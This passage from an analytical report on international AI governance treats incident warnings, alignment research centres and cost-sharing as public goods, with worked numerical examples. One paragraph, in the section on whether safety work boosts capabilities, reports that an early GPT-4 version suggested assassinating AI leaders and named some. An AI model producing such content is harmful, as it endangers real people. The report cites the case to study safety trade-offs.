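Suppose three careful developers would each report a serious incident 90% of the time, while a fourth would do so only 20% of the time. If each were equally likely to have the next incident, the chance of a warning would be 72.5%. But a careless developer is likely to have more incidents as well as to report fewer. If it accounts for 70% of them and the others for 10% each, the chance of a warning is

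0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

If the three careful developers improve to 100%, the chance rises only to 44%. If the fourth instead matches their 90%, it rises to 90%. Urgent warnings are therefore close to a weakest-link good, even though ordinary reports are not.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes preparation for AI emergencies as a public good whose benefits spread across society while its costs fall on a few. Developers have good reasons to stay silent about failures, because a company that reports one may lose customers and attract regulators. States that report disease outbreaks face a similar problem. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

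Mengesha points to two arrangements that make warnings easier to give and to understand. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization of possible emergencies within a set time. The IAEA uses a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during a crisis. For AI, Mengesha would add a registry where developers, cloud companies and governments file plans for what they would do if a given event occurred. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act.

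An AI agency could protect those who report incidents promptly and penalize those who conceal them. Penalizing an incident more heavily than its concealment would encourage silence. The agency would also need other ways to find out about incidents, such as protected channels for employees, because a rule that relies entirely on self-reporting is least effective for the most serious incidents.

### Who holds the leverage?

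No AI agency would have much leverage of its own. It would have to rely on states and companies, just as the aviation audits rely on the United States' power to restrict flights.

| Source of leverage | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | China is building its own industry, and chips already sold keep working |
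| Computing rented through the cloud | Mostly large American and Chinese companies | Developers with their own data centres do not need it |
| Access to markets | The European Union, the United States and China | It does not stop free downloads |
| Access to the best models | A few developers, mostly American, and their governments | Open-weight models follow within months |

Control over chips offers the strongest leverage because a state that cannot get enough advanced chips will struggle to train a leading model, whether or not it accepts the standard. Denying it chips therefore removes some of the danger as well as punishing the state, whereas an import ban only limits what it can sell.

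But governments now use chip controls for strategic rivalry as well as safety. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of advanced chips or chip-making equipment to China, and Trager and colleagues expect certification to be one of several conditions for buying them. If China could meet every safety standard and still not get the chips, it would have as little reason to comply as Iran had after American sanctions returned. To use chips as an incentive, the governments that control them would have to promise sales in return for verified compliance and accept that the sales would strengthen a rival.

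The European Union's leverage comes from its market. Its AI Act bars the sale of noncompliant systems in the EU, wherever they were developed, which gives European governments some influence over American and Chinese developers. But a company can respond by withholding a product from Europe, and the law has little effect on a developer that earns nothing there. Restricting market access therefore works best on companies with large foreign sales.

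### Is AI too hard to inspect?

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its radiation, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret. An inspector who finds one copy cannot know how many others exist. Critics conclude that an agency modelled on the IAEA would miss most of what it was looking for.

Training the largest models is easier to detect because it takes many thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most practical way to check, followed by remote sensing, site inspections and monitoring devices in the chips. Unfortunately, the easiest methods provide the least information. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its owner is training a dangerous model or serving customers. Monitoring devices might reveal more, but they need further research and may require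 replacing chips already in use.

Safeguards are easier to check than the objection implies, because anyone can test a model that is free to download. The American and British institutes could therefore assess GLM-5.2 without inspecting its developer's premises. Models that companies use only internally are much harder to monitor, since outsiders may not know they exist.

Inspectors might also carry secrets to a rival. Remote or automated checks could reduce that risk, but states can still choose not to use a right to inspect for political reasons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand surprise inspections of one another, yet none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

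### What if the strongest states refuse?

The United States and China would have to accept the tightest limits but are also the states best able to resist pressure to do so. At a UN meeting in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China is enthusiastic about its own organisation, but that does not mean it is offering to let inspectors into its leading laboratories.

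Supporters of an agency reply that rivals have cooperated before. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues see a similar shared interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping dangerous AI away from small groups. China and the United States were preparing their first official AI talks of Donald Trump's presidency in July 2026.

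The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it asked the nuclear powers to help inspect other countries but did not require inspections of their own weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the two leading countries, which have the most capable models. Their shared interest is therefore a better basis for joint action against criminal misuse than for limits on what either government may build.

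### Does everybody need to join?

A treaty with 190 members may add delay without adding safety if only a few countries can build the most advanced systems. This objection is largely right for restraining training and protecting model weights, because countries with no advanced developer have nothing to contribute to either, and a small group is easier to coordinate.

Guterres takes the opposite view. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. His argument is about fairness, since people everywhere live with the results. There is also a practical case for wide membership, because developers can move, abilities reach open-weight models within months, and misuse can begin in any country with computers.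 *International Institutions for Advanced AI* adds that states that start as a closed club may find it harder to recruit others later.

Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of states and expanding it, which would also put pressure on states holding up a broader agreement. The first members could give every country a say on the standards but ask for inspections only in countries with advanced developers or large data centres. Other countries would need rules against misuse and a way to pass on warnings, and most could do this with modest help.

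A small group is enough only if it contains the right members. WAICO has 38 founding members, but the United States is not one of them, and the Paris Call includes neither the United States nor China. An agreement between those two governments alone could do more to restrain AI training than either group can at present.

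## What does a best-shot problem require, and do the proposed research centres supply it?

A best-shot good needs only one success, so nobody has to wait for the slowest state. An institution that supplies one still has four tasks:

1. Choose who will do the work, so that capable states do not each leave it to another.
2. Get those who benefit to share the cost.
3. Prevent wasteful duplication without closing down extra projects that improve the odds.
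4. Spread the result to everyone who can use it.

The fourth task is easy to overlook because some best-shot goods reach everyone automatically. If one country deflects an asteroid, every country is safe from it. But a research finding can be kept secret, and then the world gets only the best finding that somebody has shared.

### How large must a joint fund be?

Under a strict best-shot rule, a new research centre adds nothing until it is larger than the largest existing effort. The three states in the earlier examples make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. If some other governments pool their money, they can build a new centre or give the money to the state with the largest effort. The table shows how much each choice adds to the level of the good. The better-shot column uses the earlier weights, which halve with each step down from the largest effort.

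| Money in the joint fund | New centre, strict best-shot | New centre, better-shot | Gift to the leader, either type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Four governments with 3 units each would add nothing to a strict best-shot good if each built its own centre, but one joint centre of 12 units would raise the level by 3. For a better-shot good, the four small centres would add about 0.9 and the joint centre would add 6.

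The last column seems to favour the leader, which in alignment research probably means a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. But the figures hold only if the leader keeps up its own spending. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, warn that public money for alignment might just pay for work that companies would have done anyway, because alignment also makes their products more useful. If the leader accepted 3 units and cut its own effort by 3, the level would stay at 9. A company may also keep its findings to itself. A joint fund therefore does most good by paying for work that the leading companies would not do, or would not publish.

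### One project or several?

Suppose three independent projects each have a 30% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

A single project with three times the money is the better choice only if its chance of success exceeds 65.7%, so tripling the budget would have to more than double a project's chance of success.

One large project can be better than several small ones if the work has a high minimum cost. If no project can succeed with less than 2 units of money, a fund of 3 units should back one project, because three projects with 1 unit each would all fail. A large project is also better when researchers already know what to build and mainly need money.

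Variety wins when nobody knows which approach will work, but the approaches have to be different. Suppose all three projects rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 60% chance of success if it is. Each project still has a 30% chance overall, yet the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.468

Three teams with the same idea are worth much less than three teams with different ones.

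A fund can also test several approaches before concentrating its money on one. If a full project costs 1 unit, and a pilot that shows whether an approach would work costs a quarter of a unit, a fund with 3 units can run eight pilots and still afford one full project. The chance that at least one of the eight approaches works is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Real pilots are less reliable, especially in alignment, where a method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. If pilots missed half of the workable approaches but never passed an unworkable one, the fund would still succeed 73% of the time.

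Alignment research currently fits the case for variety better than the case for scale. Researchers disagree about which approach will work, and many experiments need only a small team and modest computing power. Work that requires training a leading model from scratch is the exception, because few organisations can afford it.

### CERN and ITER

Most proposals for a joint AI laboratory take CERN as their model, and some add ITER. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, founded in 1954. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France under a 2006 agreement between the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

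| Task | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the provider | Members build the main machines together at one site | Members disputed the site until Japan gave way to France |
| Share the cost | Members pay cash according to national income | Members mostly supply parts; the EU bears about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each |
| Prevent waste | One large accelerator, with competing detectors | One reactor, but several members make the same kinds of part |
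| Spread the result | The founding convention requires CERN to make its results generally available | Members share the intellectual property |

CERN combines scale and variety. Its Large Hadron Collider was too expensive for one country, so members built a single machine together. But separate teams designed its two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, in different ways. Both teams reported the Higgs boson in July 2012, and each result made the other more credible. An AI centre could copy this by sharing one large stock of chips among several teams that pursue different ideas.

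CERN's finances are steady because member countries commit to funding it for at least seven years, as *Building CERN for AI* notes (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). Together they pay roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. But steady dues leave little room for unexpected costs. In 2001 CERN found that the collider would cost nearly a fifth more than planned, so it borrowed money, cut other research and extended the schedule. CERN had approved the collider in 1994 and hoped to finish it by 2005, but it first carried beams in September 2008. A fault nine days later delayed the first collisions until November 2009.

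ITER has fared much worse. In 2006 its members expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to start the reactor in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034 and full-power fusion experiments in 2039. Their plan added €5 billion to a cost that had already passed €20 billion.

Some of the delay came from technical difficulty and some from the way members pay. Each member wanted its own industry to learn how to build a reactor, so six of them made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. Europe and South Korea each made sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and engineers later had to repair sections whose edges were not accurate enough to weld together. The central organisation could not order members' agencies to fix such problems, since each agency answered to its own government. Funding was also uncertain. In 2008 the US Congress cut the US contribution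 from a requested $160 million to about $11 million.

France and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and the members were deadlocked over the site from late 2003 until mid-2005. Japan gave way in return for extra contracts and staff posts, and for European support for a Japanese director-general. Compensation of this kind can settle who supplies a best-shot good, as Cornes and Hartley's theory suggests, but negotiating it takes time.

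An AI centre would have one advantage over both projects, because it could buy chips that already exist instead of inventing its main equipment. Its main disadvantage is that chips age quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, and the collider took 14 years from approval to first beam. A centre that took as long would have to replace its chips three times before it produced anything.

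### The AI Safety Project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a Safety Project that would study how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse, using its own computing power and models that leading developers agreed to share. Unlike CERN and ITER, it need not be intergovernmental. Its founders would probably be governments that take AI risk seriously, such as the United States and Britain, together with AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would broaden later so that developers around the world would recognise and use the research.

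The proposal handles the spread of results well. The Project would publish findings that matter for safety, while members would jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Everyone would get the public good, but members would also get something outsiders could not have for free, which gives states a reason to join and pay. Findings that are both important for safety and commercially valuable would be harder to handle, since members would have an incentive to classify them as commercial.

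The proposal is much vaguer about funding. It gives no budget and does not say how members would divide the cost, so nobody can tell whether the centre would be larger than the biggest existing safety effort. It also does not say whether the centre would run one research programme or several.

### Plans for a "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers quite different projects. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* lists choices the phrase leaves open, including the project's goals, which countries take part, and whether it starts from scratch or builds on existing companies. In the best-known version, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, proposed in July 2024 that Europe pool its resources for AI research as it had done with CERN.

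The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published the most detailed plans. The first, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), calls for several research bets on trustworthy AI, one central site for researchers and one to five sites for computing. This is close to CERN's arrangement, in which competing teams share machinery.

In the 2025 blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues, the centre would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, national governments and private partners would pay most of this in advance. The founders would be EU countries and close partners, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada as the natural candidates from outside the European Economic Area. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to sensitive work, while partial members would see only the less sensitive part.

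Research would follow two tracks. On the first, programme directors would fund teams in universities and companies across Europe. On the second, the centre's own staff would work on sensitive or very large projects at a secure site. Each programme director would have to defend a plan during a three-month trial before getting full funding. This trial is a limited form of the pilot stage described above. The two tracks also ease the problem that ITER had with its members' industries, because several countries could host research without dividing the central laboratory among themselves.

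The centre would at first publish its models for anyone to use. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved firms, and it would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them. Programmes would last five to seven years before turning mainly to sharing their findings. That is too slow for safety methods, because a developer about to release a dangerous model needs the best available method at once.

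The larger difficulty is that alignment is only one of the centre's purposes. The centre would also build leading models, develop applications and improve Europe's economic position. A government could reasonably want all of these, but the centre's total budget is a poor guide to how much safety research it would produce.

The EU has started something far smaller. In November 2025 it launched RAISE, a research institute run as a distributed network, which will receive €107 million, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. That is about 0.3% of the proposed budget for a CERN for AI. According to ERA Portal Austria (2025), the plan also provides for access to future "AI Gigafactories", the EU's name for very large computing centres, and €75 million for training people. RAISE mainly aims to promote the use of AI in science, not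 to make AI safe.

Critics wanted the EU to make a clearer choice. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*, Max Reddel says the EU could give academics more computing power, set up an agency to fund ambitious projects, or build a true frontier laboratory, but that its strategy tries to do too much at once. A commentary in Science Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, calls for a single pan-European research centre. For alignment, though, a network could be better if it funded different approaches and could give the successful ones much more money.

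In February 2026 the European Commission opened a competition for one project to train a leading European model, according to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026). Choosing a single winner makes sense because training such a model has a high minimum cost. The competition shows that European institutions can select one provider, but they are buying a more capable model.

### The Alignment Project

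Of these three efforts, only the Alignment Project, led by Britain's AISI, already funds alignment research internationally. It began in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million) and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Its funders include government institutes in Britain, Canada and Australia, charitable foundations, and the companies Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

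The Project chooses its providers by competition. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners work on very different ideas. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. A team at Stanford is trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

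This is the variety that the probability calculation favours. One selection process for the whole fund also helps prevent accidental duplication, because the same staff see every proposal. But each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favour work that suits its products.

Most grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average is roughly £450,000. Researchers can also get credits for cloud computing and for querying companies' models. DIGIT put the cloud credits at up to £5 million when the Project began. These sums can pay for early experiments and mathematical work, but not for training a model close to the leading ones.

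The Project is weaker on spreading results. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants how they will share their findings, but it imposes no general duty to publish. For-profit companies can apply, and private investors may fund commercial alignment products. Commercial products can spread quickly, but a company that owns a useful method may charge for it or keep part of it secret. The funders could fix this by requiring every grantee to publish within a set time unless an independent panel judged publication dangerous.

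The most serious gap is funding after the first round. When AISI announced the awards, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. By August it said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The Project has paid for something like the eight pilots in the earlier example, but nobody has set aside money for a full-scale version of whatever works.

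### How do these sums compare with company spending?

The three efforts differ enormously in size and in how they obtain models.

| | Safety Project | CERN for AI (2025 blueprint) | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Proposal | Running since 2025 |
| Budget | Not stated | €30–35 billion over three years | Over £27 million |
| Members or funders | Governments, companies and civil society groups | EU countries and close partners, plus companies | Three national AI safety institutes, other public bodies, companies and foundations |
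| Computing power | Its own | Its own, at a cost of about €25 billion | Cloud credits |
| Leading models | By agreement with developers | Trains its own | Query credits |
| Publication | Safety findings public | Open at first, restricted as risks grow | Plan for sharing results required |

Leading companies spend far more than any of these. Petropoulos and colleagues report that in January 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, and that OpenAI and its partners announced a first investment of $100 billion in American data centres, though they had yet to secure all the money. The CERN for AI would spend about €8 billion a year on data centres, roughly a tenth of what Microsoft planned. The Alignment Project's £27 million equals about four hours of Microsoft's planned spending. The gap has probably widened since. Early in 2026 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each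 forecast capital spending of more than $100 billion for the year.

The gap in chips was also wide. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in the EU's shared supercomputers in 2024, when Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year.

But under the best-shot rule, a safety centre has to exceed the largest existing effort on safety, not what companies spend on data centres, most of which run products for customers. Companies do not publish what they spend on safety. If Microsoft had put 1% of its $80 billion in data-centre spending into alignment, it would have spent $800 million, more than 20 times the Alignment Project's funding. A CERN for AI that devoted a tenth of its budget to alignment would spend at least €1 billion a year on it, which might well be the largest effort in the world.

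Company spending on safety is also less dependable than its size suggests. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. A joint centre with funding fixed for seven years could offer researchers more dependable support than a company under commercial pressure might.

### Would a safety centre make AI more powerful?

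A safety centre would almost certainly advance AI capabilities to some extent, because safety and capability research overlap. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, research that reveals how a model works internally makes the model easier to supervise and to improve. They add that organisations can exploit the overlap by describing ordinary capability research as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing".

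Even training a model to do what people want can make it more dangerous, because it becomes easier to misuse. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues quote a tester of the early version who posed as an anti-AI radical. The model suggested assassinating AI leaders and named some.

Guest and colleagues recommend that public institutions judge a project by how much it reduces large-scale risk relative to how much more useful it makes AI. This also steers public money away from work companies would do anyway. Tests for dangerous abilities, shutdown mechanisms and tools for monitoring models generally do well by this measure, while work on general reliability does less well. If a finding could be misused, Guest and colleagues suggest sharing it only with groups working to reduce risk, perhaps through national AI safety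 institutes.

Better safety research can also increase risk by encouraging early release. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from releasing a model, while an accident would cause losses of 50 for the developer and 950 for everyone else. If the chance of an accident is 30%, the developer expects to lose 15 and withholds the model. If new research cuts the chance to 10%, the developer's expected loss falls to 5 and it releases the model, leaving everyone else with an expected loss of 95. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". They propose that regulators decide which risks are acceptable, so a research centre cannot solve the problem by itself.

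The objection is strongest against a CERN for AI, because that centre would train leading models. It would add one more organisation with weights worth stealing, and publishing its early models could help weaker developers catch up. The Alignment Project carries much less of this risk, because its grants are too small to produce a leading model. A Safety Project that studied other developers' models would fall in between.

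### Would it take researchers away from companies?

Moving researchers from companies to a public centre can weaken the best safety work as well as spread it. If a company's effort is 9 and a public centre's is 5, moving 2 units of talent to the centre leaves both at 7. Under a strict best-shot rule, if the company was sharing everything it learned, the world's level falls from 9 to 7. If it was sharing nothing, the level available to everyone else rises from 5 to 7. The move is therefore most useful when companies keep their safety findings secret.

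Companies also need safety researchers close to the models they build. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests letting company researchers hold a second post at the centre or advise it. This would keep their expertise inside the company, though researchers with two employers may have to keep each employer's secrets from the other.

Recruiting people from outside the field avoids most of the problem. The Alignment Project's economists and physicists were not working in company safety teams, so paying them adds to the total effort. Public bodies can also compete for specialists if they are free to hire quickly. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By contrast, Petropoulos and colleagues say the EU's AI Office has struggled to attract well-known experts.

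### Could it study the best models?

A centre that cannot examine leading models may solve problems that no longer matter. Developers have good reasons to refuse access, because a visiting researcher could copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers or learn how to build a similar model.

How much access researchers need depends on their work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that people who design tests can often query a model as its customers do. Those who study a model's internal workings need its weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough. The centre could also divide information among teams and review results before publication, so that few people see enough to reproduce a model.

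Open-weight models have weakened this objection since 2023. Researchers can now download models that are only months behind the leading ones and examine or alter them without permission. But they cannot learn from these models how a company trains its newest system, or how that system behaves before release. To study that, a centre still needs the developer's agreement, which the developer can withdraw. Member governments could make access more secure by tying it to something developers want, such as public contracts or permission to sell their models.

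## How should costs be shared when every contribution adds up?

Free riding does the most harm to summation goods, where one party's dollar buys as much as another's. A state that withholds its payment keeps all the money and loses only a little of the good, and it can hope that somebody else's dollar will replace its own. By contrast, one provider can fully supply a best-shot good while everyone else free rides, and a state that neglects a weakest-link good lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. Testing AI models and reporting incidents are largely summation goods.

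### The neutrality result

Suppose three states have incomes of 10, 12 and 14. Each keeps part of its income and gives the rest to a shared good, and its welfare is the amount it keeps multiplied by the level of the good. Giving one more unit lowers the first number by 1 and raises the second by 1, so a state does best when the two are equal. If the level of the good is G, each of the three states keeps G, and the good itself takes another G, so

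4G = 36

and G is 9. The states give 1, 3 and 5, and each has a welfare of 9 × 9, or 81. They could all do better. If each gave half its income, the level would be 18 and their welfare would be 90, 108 and 126.

If the richest state now transfers 2 to the poorest, all three have 12. Each contributes 3 and keeps 9, so the total is still 9. The poorest state contributes 2 more than before, and the richest 2 less. Peter Warr established this neutrality result, that shifting income among contributors leaves the total unchanged, in 1983, and *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it.

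The result fails when any of these conditions does:

- The same states must go on contributing. If the poorest state instead hands 3 to the richest, it stops giving altogether, and the other two raise the total to 9.67. Sandler notes that moving income from a state that gives nothing to one that contributes also raises the total.
- A unit must cost every state the same. Moving money to a state that can produce the good more cheaply increases supply.
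- Giving must bring the giver no private reward.
- States must ignore their effect on prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result breaks down if they take account of how their contributions change the relative prices of other goods.

Neutrality is also incomplete in the laboratory. When James Andreoni taxed student players to pay for a public good in a 1993 experiment, they cut their voluntary gifts by roughly 70% of the tax rather than the full amount. Still, aid from one contributor to another, which can greatly increase the supply of a weakest-link good, probably adds little to the supply of a summation good, so an institution has to change what each state gains by paying.

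### Four remedies

**Assessed contributions** fix each state's share in advance, so states decide only the size of the budget. If the three states pay in proportion to income, all three prefer a level of 18. A vote for a larger budget also commits the other members to pay more, which may be why Sandler describes assessments as a way to induce matching. But a state can still gain by withholding its share. If the poorest state kept its 5 while the others still paid their 13, its welfare would rise from 90 to 130.

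**Matching** lowers the price of giving. If a foundation adds one unit for each unit the states give, the states still give 9 and total contributions reach 18. If the foundation donates the same 9 units without conditions, the states cut their giving to 2.67 and total contributions reach only 11.67.

The United States matches other donors' contributions to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. In November 2025 it pledged $4.6 billion, at $1 for every $2 from other donors, according to RESULTS's *U.S. recommits to 1:2 match for Global Fund* (2025). A $2 contribution from another donor can therefore add $3 to the fund. But if other donors gave only $7 billion, a strict match would cut the American payment to $3.5 billion. Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment* confirms that the full $4.6 billion depends partly on other donors increasing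 their contributions.

**Private benefits** go only to states that pay. In the earlier four-state example, a state lost 0.6 on each unit it gave to a summation good when b was 0.4. A reward worth more than 0.6 per unit, such as early access to test results, would make giving worthwhile. If an institution can exclude non-payers completely, it can run the good as a club and charge a fee, as the satellite network INTELSAT did. That would work for a private testing service but not for protection from a dangerous model, which non-payers also receive.

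The neutrality result does not apply to **outside donors** because their money comes from beyond the group. They can supply a large share of a small budget. Of the $37 million that one UN climate trust fund received in the first eight months of 2026, foundations gave about half and Bloomberg Philanthropies alone gave a third, according to UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). Such gifts may lead governments to give less, as the foundation's unconditional gift did in the example. A fund that relies on one donor is also left short of money when that donor leaves.

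### UN peacekeeping

The UN's regular budget charges members broadly according to their capacity to pay, starting from national income. For peacekeeping, poorer states get discounts of up to 90%, which the five permanent members of the Security Council cover, according to a United Nations budget document. The table gives regular rates for 2025–27 and peacekeeping rates for 2026, both from the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024). The last column applies the 2026 rates to the whole $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget for 2026–27.

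| Member | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Peacekeeping bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.00% | 26.14% | $1.33 billion |
| China | 20.00% | 23.77% | $1.21 billion |
| Japan | 6.93% | 6.93% | $353 million |
| Germany | 5.69% | 5.69% | $290 million |
| Britain | 3.99% | 4.74% | $242 million |
| France | 3.86% | 4.58% | $234 million |
| Russia | 2.09% | 2.49% | $127 million |
| India | 1.11% | 0.22% | $11 million |
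| Ethiopia | 0.01% | 0.001% | $51,000 |

The permanent members pay about 19% more than their regular rates. The surcharge makes some sense as a charge for the power each has to veto a mission. The scale also gives some members much more reason than others to want a large budget. Each dollar the United States pays comes with $2.83 from everyone else, while each dollar Ethiopia pays comes with almost $100,000.

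UN members are legally required to pay their share of peacekeeping costs, but the UN does not always receive the full amount on time. Congress has capped American payments at 25% of the peacekeeping budget, which at current rates leaves a shortfall of about $58 million a year. By March 2025, the cap and late payments had left the United States about $1.1 billion in arrears, which made it harder for the UN to reimburse the countries that send troops, according to Better World Campaign's *UN Budget, Explained* (2025).

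The regular budget has the same problem. In October 2025, Inter Press Service reported that the United States owed $1.5 billion of the $1.87 billion in unpaid dues. The penalty for not paying is weak because a member loses its General Assembly vote only once it owes at least two full years' dues.

An accounting rule made the shortage worse. If members owed 100 but paid 80, and the UN therefore spent only 80, it had to credit the unpaid 20 against their future bills. When the General Assembly adopted the $5.1 billion budget, it agreed to stop crediting members with money the UN had never collected, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds*. A new AI body could avoid both problems by keeping a cash reserve and crediting only money it had received.

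### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, also deals with a summation good, but its costs fall on a smaller group. Its Multilateral Fund has helped developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals since 1991. Since a cut in emissions helps the ozone layer equally wherever it is made, rich countries can protect themselves by paying for cuts where they are cheap.

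Only developed countries and former Soviet states must contribute to the Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* caps the United States' share at 22%, or $38.5 million a year for 2024–26, and raises the other payers' UN rates by about 69% to cover the rest. Japan's share is 13.6% and Germany's is 10.4%. The treaty classes China as a developing country, so it pays nothing, although it now pays almost a quarter of the cost of UN peacekeeping. A scale that sorts countries into payers and recipients can become outdated as their economies grow.

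The Multilateral Fund's three-year budgets stayed between $450 million and $573 million from 1994 to 2023, then rose to $965 million for 2024–26, according to its own figures. New contributions grew much less, from $475 million to $525.6 million, and most of the rest of the 2024–26 budget was money left over from earlier periods.

The treaty's technical advisers estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion would be needed for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Only $360 million of that is new money, down nearly a third from the previous period.

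The agreed budget is 57% of the lowest estimate of need. Free riding may explain part of the shortfall, but $335 million of the budget is carryover, which suggests that the Fund has also had trouble spending the money it had. Contributors can reasonably ask it to spend the carryover before they give more.

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances under the treaty. The Fund explains only part of this success, because the treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, and chemical companies found affordable substitutes. Countries that share costs also need to check what the money buys. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, still don't match the emissions that countries report, and in Kigali the parties asked for more scientific analysis of the gap.

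### Dividing $100 million for AI safety

Suppose five parties want to spend $100 million a year on shared AI evaluation and risk assessment. The parties and figures in the table are illustrative. The second column shows the most each party would pay for the whole programme, and the columns after it show what each would be billed under three rules, all in millions of dollars.

| Party | Value to it | Bill by income | Bill by computing power | Bill by benefit |
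|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI power | 50 | 35 | 65 | 25 |
| Rival AI power | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rich bloc with few AI developers | 80 | 25 | 8 | 40 |
| Small rich state | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Large developing country | 10 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The programme is worth twice its cost, but under two of the three rules at least one party would refuse to join. If the parties split the cost by income, the developing country would pay 15 for something it values at 10, so it would refuse. This is a good reason to give poor states a discount, as the UN does. The rich bloc does best under the computing rule, where it pays only 8 for tests of other parties' models.

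Under the computing rule, the leading power would lose $15 million, so it refuses. If the other four then split the whole $100 million in proportion to their computing power, the rival's share rises from $20 million to $57 million and it leaves too. The small state and the developing country would then owe $33 million and $13 million, more than the programme is worth to them, so they also leave. The rich bloc would have to pay $100 million for something it values at $80 million, so the programme collapses.

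Charging parties according to how much they benefit leaves them all better off, but it gives each a reason to understate its gain. If the rich bloc says the programme is worth 40 to it instead of 80, its bill falls from 40 to 25. Income is much easier to check than benefit, and computing power is somewhere in between. An American company can own a data centre in Malaysia that a firm from a third country rents, so the parties would have to decide whether to charge the host, the owner or the user. Each party would also have a reason to hide chips.

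A rule that combines computing power and income can work better than either measure alone. If w is the weight on computing power and 1 − w is the weight on income, the leading power pays 35 + 30w and the developing country pays 15 − 13w. Both gain if w is between about 0.39 and 0.5. At 0.45, the leading power pays 48.5 and the developing country pays just over 9. The range is narrow, and with other figures there could be no weight at which both gain.

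Sharing costs fairly does not stop free riding. Under the benefit rule, the leading power gains 25 if it pays, but it would gain 50 if it left and the other four carried on. They could threaten to cancel the programme unless everyone pays, but the leading power might not believe them, because each would still be better off with the programme than without it. The leading power would then pay only if paying brought it private benefits worth more than 25, such as early warning of flaws in its own models or a larger say in what the programme tests.

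### Who pays for scientific assessment?

The programme may need different arrangements for testing models and for summarising the science, because work on a summary need not add up the way tests of different models do. Two international assessments of AI already exist.

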